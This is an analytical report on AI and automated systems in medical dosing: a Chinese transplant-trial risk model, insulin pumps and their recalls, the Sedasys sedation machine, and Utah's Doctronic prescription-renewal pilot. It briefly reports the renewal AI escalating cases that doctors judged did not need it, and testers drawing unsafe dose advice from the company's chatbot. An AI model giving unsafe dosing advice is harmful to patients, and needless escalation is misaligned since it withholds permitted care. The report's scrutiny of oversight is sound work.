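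In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks*, Chen and Gale compare the arrangement to a senior doctor delegating work to a junior one. The AI proposes the most rational prescription, and the oncologist is responsible for reviewing it. Chen and Gale think newer systems based on language models will help by letting doctors choose how much information they see and in what form. The comparison is useful, but a senior doctor usually learns over time which juniors to trust, partly by seeing their mistakes.

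Preventive treatment makes this kind of learning difficult. In the example of 100 patients, 40 take ruxolitinib and 37 of them stay free of severe disease. The drug protects 9 of those 37, and the other 28 would have stayed free of severe disease anyway. Nobody can tell which patients the drug protected. Doctors will see mostly good results whether they accept every prescription or decline some at random, so they learn very little from individual cases about when they should have objected.

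The need for expertise also limits where hospitals could use such a system safely. Chen and Gale conclude that only skilled doctors can safely use the most sophisticated models, which they call "physician-complementing". In their example, such a model raises skilled doctors' performance from 70 to 90 out of 100 and less-skilled doctors' from 50 to 60. If they are right, a doctor's right to object may protect patients least in hospitals with few transplant specialists.

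### Agreement, deference or no alternative

Chen and Gale report that most doctors and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe, and Zhang and colleagues describe compliance as high. Compliance may have been high because the doctors considered each case and agreed. Many may have wanted to prevent a disease that often kills and thought a small dose of a familiar drug was a reasonable way to do it.

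The doctors may also have agreed out of deference. They worked at the hospital that had developed the model, so some were reviewing a project run by their colleagues. Those who couldn't evaluate the score might have assumed it was right, which would be automation bias if it was wrong. Patients' agreement adds little reassurance, because patients depend on their doctors' advice and are even less able to assess a risk score.

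Doctors may also have accepted prescriptions, even if they distrusted daGOAT, because they had no better way to estimate a patient's risk. The blood-protein scores had performed poorly. Declining is also riskier for the doctor personally. If the patient then develops severe disease, the doctor has overruled a warning, whereas an infection after accepting the drug can seem like bad luck.

The trial's entry rules probably raised acceptance too. Patients had to consent before joining, and the protocol excluded people who couldn't tolerate ruxolitinib or would face great risk by taking part. These rules are sensible in a trial, but they kept out some of the patients with the clearest reasons for refusal.

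The acceptance rate for a system like this also depends on whether low-risk patients are counted. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are low-risk and doctors agree to give all of them no extra treatment, but accept only 28 of the 40 ruxolitinib prescriptions for the others. The overall acceptance rate is then 88%, while the rate for ruxolitinib prescriptions is 70%.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking doctors for their own plan before showing them the AI's. They could also test the effect of the default by giving half the doctors a completed prescription and the other half the same recommendation beside a blank form. If 90% of the first group and 70% of the second ordered the drug, the completed form would account for about 20 percentage points of the first group's rate.

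### Asking doctors across China

The trial involved one hospital and one drug, so the team also surveyed doctors elsewhere. The survey ran from May to September 2025, and 3,493 doctors from 76 hospitals in 14 provinces took part. Zhang and colleagues excluded unfinished, rushed and inconsistent responses, which left 2,708. Of these doctors, 78% expected to be ready to use AI to prescribe a drug within five years.

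Shen, Gong and colleagues (2025) state in the survey's protocol, *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, that they had developed the AI agent tested in the transplant trial, so they had an interest in the survey's results. They followed good practice by publishing the protocol before the results, but some features of the survey may have encouraged favourable answers. Hospital managers chose which doctors to invite, and the research team sent moderators to the sessions. Under the protocol, respondents also watched a short video that linked AI to China's next Five-Year Plan and mentioned "new productivity gains" as well as possible risks.

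Zhang and colleagues didn't use the answers of 785 doctors, and they acknowledge that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about AI. If none of the 785 expected to be ready within five years, the share who did would fall from 78% of the doctors counted to 61% of everyone who took part. That would still be a majority, but about 75% of the respondents worked in large, top-tier hospitals, which handle 52% of China's hospital admissions.

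Zhang's team used the answers to sort doctors into two groups of nearly equal size, "optimists" and "pragmatists". Doctors who rated themselves as good at using medical AI had about three times the odds of being optimists. Men had somewhat higher odds than women, partly because they reported more experience with medical AI. Age, seniority, hospital level and the wealth of the province made no significant difference.

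These factors predict a doctor's profile, which is only loosely related to willingness to use the technology. Among optimists, 81.5% expected to be ready within five years, compared with 74.8% of pragmatists. The two groups are also not very stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the respondents, the share of optimists varied widely and averaged 64.5%, up from 50%. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that differences in experience cause differences in optimism, but the survey measured both at the same time, and doctors who already like AI may use it more.

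Doctors were most comfortable with AI prescribing in cases they could easily check. As a good place to start, about 74% chose situations with standard treatment guidelines, 55% chose decisions about whether to continue a current treatment, and only 44% chose decisions that involve many variables, such as those in the transplant trial. Of five features of a prescribing system, they ranked convenience and proven effectiveness well above explanations. Almost half wanted the AI to shorten their working hours without lowering the quality of care, but doctors may save little time if they examine each prescription closely enough to find a reason to object.

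The survey did not show that involving a doctor made respondents more receptive. Zhang and colleagues infer a preference for doctors' involvement from one question, which asked whether it mattered more that a medical AI system worked as promised or that it preserved the doctor's autonomy. About 66% chose autonomy. But the question didn't mention a system that prescribes without a doctor, and the introductory video had already defined AI prescribing as requiring a doctor's approval. The 78% therefore refers to AI prescribing with that approval. To measure the effect of a doctor's involvement, researchers would have to describe a system that requires approval to half the respondents and a fully autonomous one to the rest.

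## Machines that set and deliver the dose: insulin pumps and automated sedation

In the Tianjin trial, a doctor could look at each prescription before the patient took the drug. Nobody can do that with an automated insulin pump, which typically recalculates the dose every five minutes, even while the user is asleep. Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies, also changed doses without a clinician's permission, but only to lower them. Many people with diabetes now rely on automated pumps, but the maker of Sedasys withdrew it less than three years after US approval.

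### How a pump sets its own dose

Automated insulin delivery is a closed loop. Each time the sensor sends a reading, the algorithm predicts where glucose is heading and sets the insulin dose to give before the next reading.

In a simplified example, glucose is 150 mg/dL and rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, and the algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. At that rate, glucose would reach 210. Insulin already in the body should lower it by 20 in that time, so the algorithm predicts 190, 80 above the target of 110. If one unit lowers this user's glucose by 40, reaching the target would take 2 units. The algorithm doesn't give all of that at once, because the prediction may be wrong. If the user normally gets 0.05 units of background insulin every five minutes, the algorithm might give 0.15 units and then recalculate. If it had predicted a glucose of 65, it would have given none.

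Manufacturers also typically cap how much insulin the algorithm can give, and have the pump return to a preset rate if the sensor signal disappears for long. A cap slows the harm from a false reading but can't prevent it. Suppose the cap is four times the example's background rate of 0.6 units an hour, or 2.4 units an hour. A sensor that reads far too high could then cause the pump to give 1.8 extra units in an hour, enough to lower glucose by 72 mg/dL.

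Most commercial systems are "hybrid" closed loops, meaning the user still tells the pump about meals. Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so a pump that responds only after glucose rises always delivers the insulin too late. The clinic chooses the initial settings, such as the background rate and correction factor, and reviews the pump's records afterwards. The user changes the sensor and tubing and responds to alarms.

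Researchers are also trying to remove the mealtime step. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a pilot study of AIDANET, a fully closed-loop insulin system run by a very small neural network, in six adults with type 1 diabetes. Participants' glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time when they didn't announce meals, and 70.5% of the time with a simplified mealtime dose that needed little input. The study was too small to show whether the extra input helped.

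### What the trials found

Good evidence supports automated insulin delivery. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults. Automated delivery kept blood glucose in the target range for 22 percentage points more of the time than conventional insulin treatment did (95% confidence interval 17 to 27), or more than five extra hours a day.

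Young children with type 1 diabetes also benefit from automated insulin pumps. The review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* includes a trial by Wadwa and colleagues in 102 children under six, who can't manage their own insulin. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with an automated pump, and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care.

A pump could improve these figures by giving more insulin and causing more dangerous lows, so time below 70 mg/dL also matters. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who used a fully closed loop for 20 days and their usual insulin for another 20. Time in range was 52.8% with the loop and 37.7% without it. Time below 70 mg/dL was very low in both periods, at 0.1% and 0.2%. The total daily dose didn't differ, which suggests the loop improved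 control by timing insulin better rather than by giving more. The one severe low during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

Closed-loop insulin delivery reached general hospital wards well before doctors in Shanghai were given a day's doses from iNCDSS to confirm. Bally and colleagues published a randomised trial of it on those wards in 2018.

Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven trials, covering dosing advice as well as pumps, and none found an increase in severe low blood sugar or other serious harm. But trials this small and short are poor at detecting rare faults. If a fault injured one user in 1,000 each year, probably none of the 436 people who used automated delivery in the trials pooled by Ali and colleagues would have been injured, even over a full year. Most of what is known about such faults comes from recalls.

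### Faults that stop the insulin

In February 2024, the US company Tandem Diabetes Care released a new version of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash, restart and crash again, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. Each cycle sent more Bluetooth traffic to the pump and drained its battery. This could happen even when the dosing algorithm was working correctly. According to FDA's recall record, the pump then shuts down earlier than expected and stops delivering insulin, and glucose may rise to a dangerous level.

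By mid-April, FDA had received reports of 224 injuries and no deaths, from more than 85,000 active downloads. Some users still had the problem after the first update, so Tandem released another in August, according to FDA. In October, Tandem told customers to delete and reinstall that version.

The same pump had a hardware fault in 2025. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes a speaker problem that could trigger an error, stop insulin delivery, cut off the user's live glucose readings and leave the pump unusable. FDA gave the fault its most serious recall class. The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) lists 700 reported adverse events, with 59 injuries. Each event involved a confirmed high glucose reading, a need for medical treatment, or both.

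It is dangerous for an insulin pump to stop because pumps normally use only fast-acting insulin. Pump users therefore lack the reserve of long-acting insulin that people who inject usually have, which keeps working for many hours. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin of its own, so a pump that fails at bedtime can lead by morning to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

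### Faults that give a wrong reading or a wrong dose

Another Tandem fault did affect the dose calculation. When a sensor loses contact with the pump, the software has to estimate what glucose did during the gap. According to itsrecalled, which reproduces official recall data, version 7.9 of the pump software estimated the trend incorrectly if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. For example, if glucose had fallen from 300 to 240 during the gap but the software treated it as rising, the pump would add insulin when it should have reduced it. The user would see a real sensor reading on the screen and have little reason to suspect the dose.

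The most serious reports concern Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors. In November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care warned that some of them gave falsely low readings. According to the FDA's alert, people who believed these readings might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin, which would raise their true glucose. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with" the problem. FOX 13 News' *FDA* (2026) gives a 7 January count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths.

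These reports don't establish that the sensors caused the deaths. People with diabetes can become dangerously ill while using an accurate sensor, and a company may report a death before anyone knows the person's actual glucose level. The size of the risk is also unclear. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* says Abbott distributed about 3 million affected sensors in the United States, but all seven deaths happened in other countries, so these figures can't be used to calculate a death rate.

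The FDA's alert describes decisions that people made themselves, but a closed loop connected to such a sensor could make the same mistake automatically. It would suspend insulin in response to falsely low glucose readings. The user in the earlier example would miss 0.6 units an hour, which by simple arithmetic raises glucose by 24 mg/dL an hour, or 144 mg/dL over a six-hour night. No low-insulin alarm would sound, because suspending insulin would be the correct response to the readings the pump received.

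Alarms can also fail. The American College of Physicians reports a recall of Dexcom glucose receivers whose speakers might not sound when glucose was dangerously high or low. A parent who sleeps because the alarm is silent makes an error of omission, but it's hard to blame them, since the device is meant to let them sleep.

### How Sedasys limited the dose

Propofol is a sedative that works within a minute or so and wears off quickly, so it suits short procedures. It also suppresses breathing, and a slightly larger dose can turn light sedation into general anaesthesia. Its US label therefore restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Gastroenterologists without an anaesthetist usually gave midazolam and an opioid instead, and patients took longer to recover.

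Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, built Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could give propofol themselves. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. The starting rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases.

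Sedasys used a sound and a vibrating handset to prompt the patient to press a button, which tested whether they were conscious. If the patient stopped responding, the machine limited how far the clinician could raise the drug's rate, and it never raised the rate by itself. It also measured breathing, oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure. If oxygen saturation fell to 92%, it paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

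Clinicians could still get around these limits by pressing a button that gave an extra 0.25 mg per kilogram, as much propofol as the maximum starting rate delivers in three minutes and 20 seconds. The machine blocked the button only for 90 seconds after the previous extra dose. It warned clinicians who pressed it while the patient had low oxygen or wasn't breathing, but it still gave the drug. In FDA's figures for colonoscopy, clinicians used the button in 77% of procedures, and it supplied 27% of the propofol. However, Talmage Egan, an anaesthetist and paid adviser to Ethicon, wrote that the dosing was by infusion only (Egan, in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*).

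### The trial compared two drugs as well as two methods

Ethicon tested Sedasys in 2007 on 1,000 patients at eight US sites. Half received propofol from the machine, and half received midazolam and an opioid from a nurse. In both groups, a gastroenterologist was in charge and the nurse had no training in general anaesthesia.

The main measure combined how far oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. A patient at 85% for 20 seconds would score 5 × 20 = 100. For colonoscopy, the average score was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with the older drugs. For upper endoscopy, in which the doctor examines the throat and stomach, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance. After a colonoscopy, patients recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes with Sedasys and 6.3 minutes with the older drugs. Doctors rated the sedation at 92 out of 100 with Sedasys and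 76 with the older drugs.

Worryingly, 12 of 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) in the other group. Some didn't respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder. These episodes were short, and none led to a serious adverse event. With so few cases, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But the trial was far too small to rule out a rare death.

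A larger problem with the trial is that the groups received different drugs, so it can't separate the machine's effect from propofol's. The faster recovery may be almost entirely due to propofol. The trial also didn't compare Sedasys with propofol given by an anaesthetist, the service it might replace.

### Approval with an anaesthetist on site

An expert panel voted eight to two in 2009 to advise FDA to approve Sedasys with conditions, but FDA refused. Its staff thought that the episodes of deep sedation made it unjustified to let more kinds of clinicians give propofol, and Ethicon had not tested whether its training would prepare them. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the society's objections, including a lack of safety data and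 the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

The second point was strong, because Sedasys could stop the drug but couldn't tilt a patient's head back, open the airway or pump air into the lungs. Anaesthetists had income at stake, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

Ethicon appealed, which FDA had allowed only once before, according to *FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System* (Becker's ASC Review). FDA approved the machine in May 2013 for healthy or mildly ill adults having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy. A team member trained in how propofol affects the heart and breathing had to watch the sedation and do nothing else. An anaesthesia professional had to be on site, ready to respond to an emergency. The society eventually dropped its opposition. *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (MIT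 Technology Review, 2016) attributes this to the limits on which procedures could use the machine.

### Why Sedasys failed

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling Sedasys, which only a handful of hospitals had used. The company said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products, and it told Ready (2016), for *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*, that safety had played no part in the decision. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reported at the time that Johnson & Johnson was also cutting about 3,000 jobs in its device business.

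Payment rules probably did much to discourage clinics from buying Sedasys, because the clinic paid for it while others got most of the savings. Gapinski (2016) quotes Carl Noback, who ran an anaesthesia company, as saying that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case and an anaesthetist cost $600 to $2,000. But an anaesthetist could bill separately, while the clinic had to pay for Sedasys supplies out of a fixed fee for the procedure. On Noback's figures, a clinic that treated 1,000 patients a year would spend $150,000 or more on supplies, and whoever paid the anaesthetists would save at least $600,000. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient, but later kept it for people who were hard to sedate because Sedasys cost more per case and took longer to set up.

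Others blame the machine's design. In *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, Mahmoud and Mason (2018) argue that it could lower the dose but not raise it, that its dosing schedule was too slow for quick procedures, and that neither doctors nor patients were satisfied with moderate sedation. The last claim fits poorly with the high ratings in the trial, but the doctors there were comparing Sedasys with midazolam. Doctors used to having an anaesthetist and a deeply sedated patient might well have been disappointed. In *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned before the launch that these procedures often require deep sedation.

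These two explanations support each other. The share of US colonoscopy patients who had an anaesthetist rose from about 14% in 2003 to almost 50% in 2013, according to studies that Ready cites. Clinics could get deeper sedation from a specialist whom somebody else paid, so they had little reason to pay for lighter sedation themselves.

Safety is a less convincing explanation for the withdrawal. beudamed, a site that reproduces FDA device records, lists a software change approved on 15 March 2016 to fix shutdowns of the Sedasys bedside monitor. Ethicon withdrew Sedasys that same month, but it would have had little reason to finish the repair if it was leaving the market because of this fault. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and wanted to continue. Its head of gastroenterology said Ethicon had told the hospital that the decision to withdraw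 was "driven purely by economics". Fear of lawsuits and the narrow range of eligible patients may also have discouraged buyers, but so few hospitals were involved that nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

### Why the pumps succeeded

Automated insulin delivery avoided most of these problems. It takes over unpaid work that mainly patients and parents had been doing day and night, so no specialist loses a fee and no bedside nurse is replaced. Patients and parents also notice the benefit themselves. In the dialysis trial, most participants said they spent less time managing their diabetes and would recommend the system.

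The alternative to the insulin pump is also weaker than the alternative to Sedasys. A person can't measure glucose and adjust insulin every five minutes for years, so even an imperfect algorithm can do better. An anaesthetist watching one patient for 20 minutes is much harder to improve on, and can do things that Sedasys could not.

Most insulin dosing errors take an hour or more to become dangerous, which often leaves pump users time to eat sugar or inject a missed dose from supplies they can carry with them. A sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes. The FDA therefore required an anaesthesia professional to be nearby, which removed part of the saving that was supposed to sell the sedation machine.

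### Dosing by hand when the device stops

That backup works only if the user can dose without the pump. Tandem Diabetes Care told people with the speaker fault to call for a replacement and switch to the backup method their doctor had prescribed. During the app recall, it advised users to carry backup insulin supplies at all times, according to Healio's *Tandem updates recall of mobile app causing rapid battery depletion* (2024).

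When a pump fails, carrying a spare syringe is easier than working out how much to inject. The user has to replace the background insulin that the pump had been giving every few minutes, estimate how much insulin is still active, and calculate mealtime and correction doses. Some of the settings they need may be stored in the failed pump. Someone who injected insulin for ten years before getting a pump has done all this many times. A child who started on an automated pump at three may never have done it, and neither may their parents. This makes never-skilling (not learning the skill in the first place) a more likely problem than deskilling (losing it).

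The recall figures don't show how well people cope. The 700 adverse events from the speaker fault include only people whose glucose rose or who needed treatment, not those who switched to injections without trouble. The figures also don't separate users who dosed badly from those who slept through the alarm or had no insulin at home. Clinics could easily test this directly by asking pump users each year to write down, without looking at the pump, the injections they would take over the next 24 hours.

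Sedasys was meant for gastroenterologists and nurses who had never learned to manage propofol by hand, so they had no such skill to lose. When the machine stopped the drug, its effects wore off within minutes, which usually made stopping the safe response. But if the patient still wasn't breathing, the team needed rescue skills they might never have used on a real patient. The FDA accepted simulator training but doubted that it could replace an anaesthetist's hands-on experience.

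FDA therefore ordered two studies before it would consider dropping the on-site requirement. In the first, researchers would record how trained teams responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the requirement in place. The second would enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing. It would fail if there were two rescues, or one caused by poor training. If the true rate were one in 1,000, about seven rescues would be expected, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 0.5%.

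## Utah's prescription renewals: removing the doctor step by step

Under Utah's plan for automated prescription renewals, doctors approve each renewal for the first 250 patients, check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then review only a sample. The plan reduces doctors' involvement much sooner than FDA would have for Sedasys procedures, where it wanted data on 7,430 patients before it would consider dropping the anaesthesia professional.

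The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The AI, supplied by the New York startup Doctronic, can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A renewal is far less dangerous than an infusion of propofol, and the pilot has moved more slowly than the plan allowed. But the plan still raises the question of how many decisions by any dosing software clinicians should check before they stop checking.

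### How a request works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the renewal process. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity online and sends a photo of the pill bottle or label. The AI reads the drug and dose, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

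Otherwise, the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the patient has had any blood tests the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It must escalate cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

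The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Only if it falls in a monthly sample of 5–10% |

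Phase One is advisory dosing, because a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Dosing becomes autonomous in Phase Two, when doctors review renewals only after they are sent. This review can still prevent harm, since a doctor who spots a problem the next day can phone a patient who has taken one tablet out of 90. In Phase Three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals and see the rest only if the AI, the patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

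### Why an unchanged dose can become wrong

A renewal decides what the patient will take for the next one to three months. The dose on the label may be the same as before, but its effect depends on the patient's body:

average drug level = daily dose ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each day. Suppose a patient takes 100 mg a day of a drug that leaves the body only through the kidneys. If the kidneys clear 100 litres a day, the average level in the blood is 1 mg per litre. If kidney function then falls by half, the level doubles to 2 mg per litre, as if the patient had started taking 200 mg a day.

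The name, drug and dose on the bottle would still match the pharmacy record. The patient's answers might not reveal the problem either, because early kidney disease often has no symptoms. A creatinine test would reveal it, but the AI's questions cover only whether the patient has had the necessary tests. A patient who had the test in the spring can honestly answer yes without knowing the result.

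A memo of 6 May from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists other information that pharmacy records don't reliably contain, including blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. A doctor may have stopped a drug at the last visit while the old prescription still looks active. Azra Bihorac's essay *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who warn that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

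The Office's main answer is that the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is only partly true, because the list leaves out warfarin and lithium but includes levothyroxine, another drug with a narrow therapeutic window. Bihorac points out that levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan both need blood tests for safe use.

The Office's own proposals also undercut its claim. The same memo recommends requiring current laboratory results for continued renewals of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also recommends removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The state has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Much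 of the rest of the list is less worrying, including hay fever tablets, vitamin D and melatonin.

### Who counts towards the first 250

News reports differ on how many renewals doctors must review before Phase Two, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) both give the figure as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Medical Economics describes this as Doctronic's requirement.

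The signed agreement sets the requirement at "the first 250 patients" in total, with no separate count for each class. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique by the health law professor Michelle Mello, also counts patients. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, and Doctronic could do more than the agreement requires.

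The agreement's list sorts 192 drugs into nine groups, so 250 reviews per group would mean 2,250 reviews. If instead 250 patients each renewed one drug, and the requests were spread evenly, doctors would review about 28 renewals per group, or just over one per drug. But common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs would probably account for many of the 250, and doctors might see no renewals for some of the riskier drugs.

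Reaching 250 patients doesn't automatically start Phase Two. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter of 21 April, Utah Department of Commerce officials wrote that the pilot was still in Phase One and that the AI must show consistent safety before Phase Two could begin. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. This report is second-hand but is the most recent account of the phase. The January headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without doctors therefore described a plan that was not yet in effect.

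### What the reviewing doctors found

The state has released results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 cases, that works out as follows:

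| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

Doctors therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. In the 87 cases, they thought the AI had been too cautious. The Office welcomes this caution in a new system but hopes to reduce it eventually.

The 65 cases in which the doctor wanted more information before renewing, such as a laboratory result, matter more for patient safety. In Phase Two, these prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before any doctor could ask for it. Not all 65 patients would necessarily have been harmed, because many of the results would probably have been normal. About three months into the pilot, the Office stated in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from the disagreements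 as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate.

Doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the doctor could both miss it and still count as agreeing. The checks on the antibiotic order in San Francisco had the same weakness, since most of them relied on the step before. The 91% also doesn't measure how many bad renewals the doctors would catch, which would require planting errors, as in the sepsis simulation.

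The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, according to Bihorac. Their requests for more information in 9% of cases suggest that they didn't approve renewals carelessly. But Doctronic can move to less supervision only if the pilot appears safe, and one of the main measures is how often its doctors agree with the AI, which gives them a conflict of interest that independent reviewers would not have.

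### The company's 97%

Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. According to Nonalgorithmic, both figures come from the company itself, and the state is only now reviewing them with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

The 91% and 97% figures may differ because they cover different periods or count agreement differently. Suppose doctors ask for a blood test before approving 9 of every 100 recommended renewals, then approve 6 of those 9 because the results are fine. Counting the doctors' first response gives 91% agreement, while counting their final decision gives 97%. Both methods are defensible, but only the first shows how often a doctor wanted something the AI hadn't obtained.

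The 97% is also separate from the 99.2% that Doctronic cited when it applied to join the state's programme. The 99.2% is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in a study of 500 urgent-care cases. Its top diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent-care cases, such as a new sore throat, are a poor test of whether an AI can tell that a prescription written five years ago no longer suits a patient.

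"No adverse events" is also hard to interpret. Doctronic has to report the harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who feels dizzy for a month may go to their own doctor instead of telling the company.

Later figures suggest that the AI completed far fewer than 72% of renewal requests. Bihorac cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER, a public radio station, published on 22 October. From January to September, the pilot received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them (less than 26%). If the pilot was still in Phase One, "completed" presumably includes a doctor's approval. The 72% may cover only cases in which the AI reached a decision, while the 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list.

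Demand was also much lower than Doctronic had hoped. In January, its founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

The same data include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If the doctors reviewed 600 renewals, 13 would be 2.2% (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2% to 3.7%), but the actual number reviewed could be higher or lower. Flagged renewals are not necessarily dangerous, but 13 is too many to treat the pilot's record as flawless.

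### What a clean review period can show

Suppose that doctors had found no serious errors in the first 250 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If each renewal has the same chance p of being seriously wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians often treat a rate as compatible with the results until this chance falls below 5%. That happens at a rate of about 1.2% for 250 cases and about 0.3% for 1,000 cases. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this rate.

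Even a 0.3% rate of serious errors would add up at the scale Doctronic hoped for. It would mean 60 serious errors in 20,000 renewals, and a rate of 1.2% would mean 240. These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be much smaller, but the review period alone couldn't rule them out. If one renewal in 200 were seriously wrong, doctors reviewing 250 cases would still have a 29% chance of finding no errors.

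These calculations also assume that doctors notice every serious error. If they caught 83%, as in the sepsis simulation, the upper limit for 250 cases would rise from 1.2% to about 1.4%. If they caught half, it would be 2.4%. Because the doctors see only what the AI has collected, errors caused by missing information could be especially hard to catch.

Renewals also differ by drug, so an error rate based mostly on cholesterol tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners. If 28 reviews in one group of drugs found no errors, the upper limit on that group's error rate would be about 10%. Several renewals for the same patient also provide less information than the same number for different patients. If Doctronic changes the software, earlier results may not apply to the new version. The agreement provides for regular updates to the AI's clinical guidelines, so 1,250 patients might not all have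 used the same system.

Sampling in Phase Three would catch common problems better than rare ones. At the pace of the first nine months, the AI would complete fewer than 67 renewals a month, and doctors would review about three to seven of them. If 1% of renewals were seriously wrong, doctors would find one on average every 15 to 30 months, assuming they recognised every error. It could help if doctors reviewed every blood-thinner renewal and only a few for hay fever tablets.

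Outside testers obtained unsafe dose advice from the company's chatbot. A review of ordinary requests might never reveal this kind of weakness.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, it sent a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, recommending immediate suspension until further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The members argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and interactions, and adjust the dose safely. Without this, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

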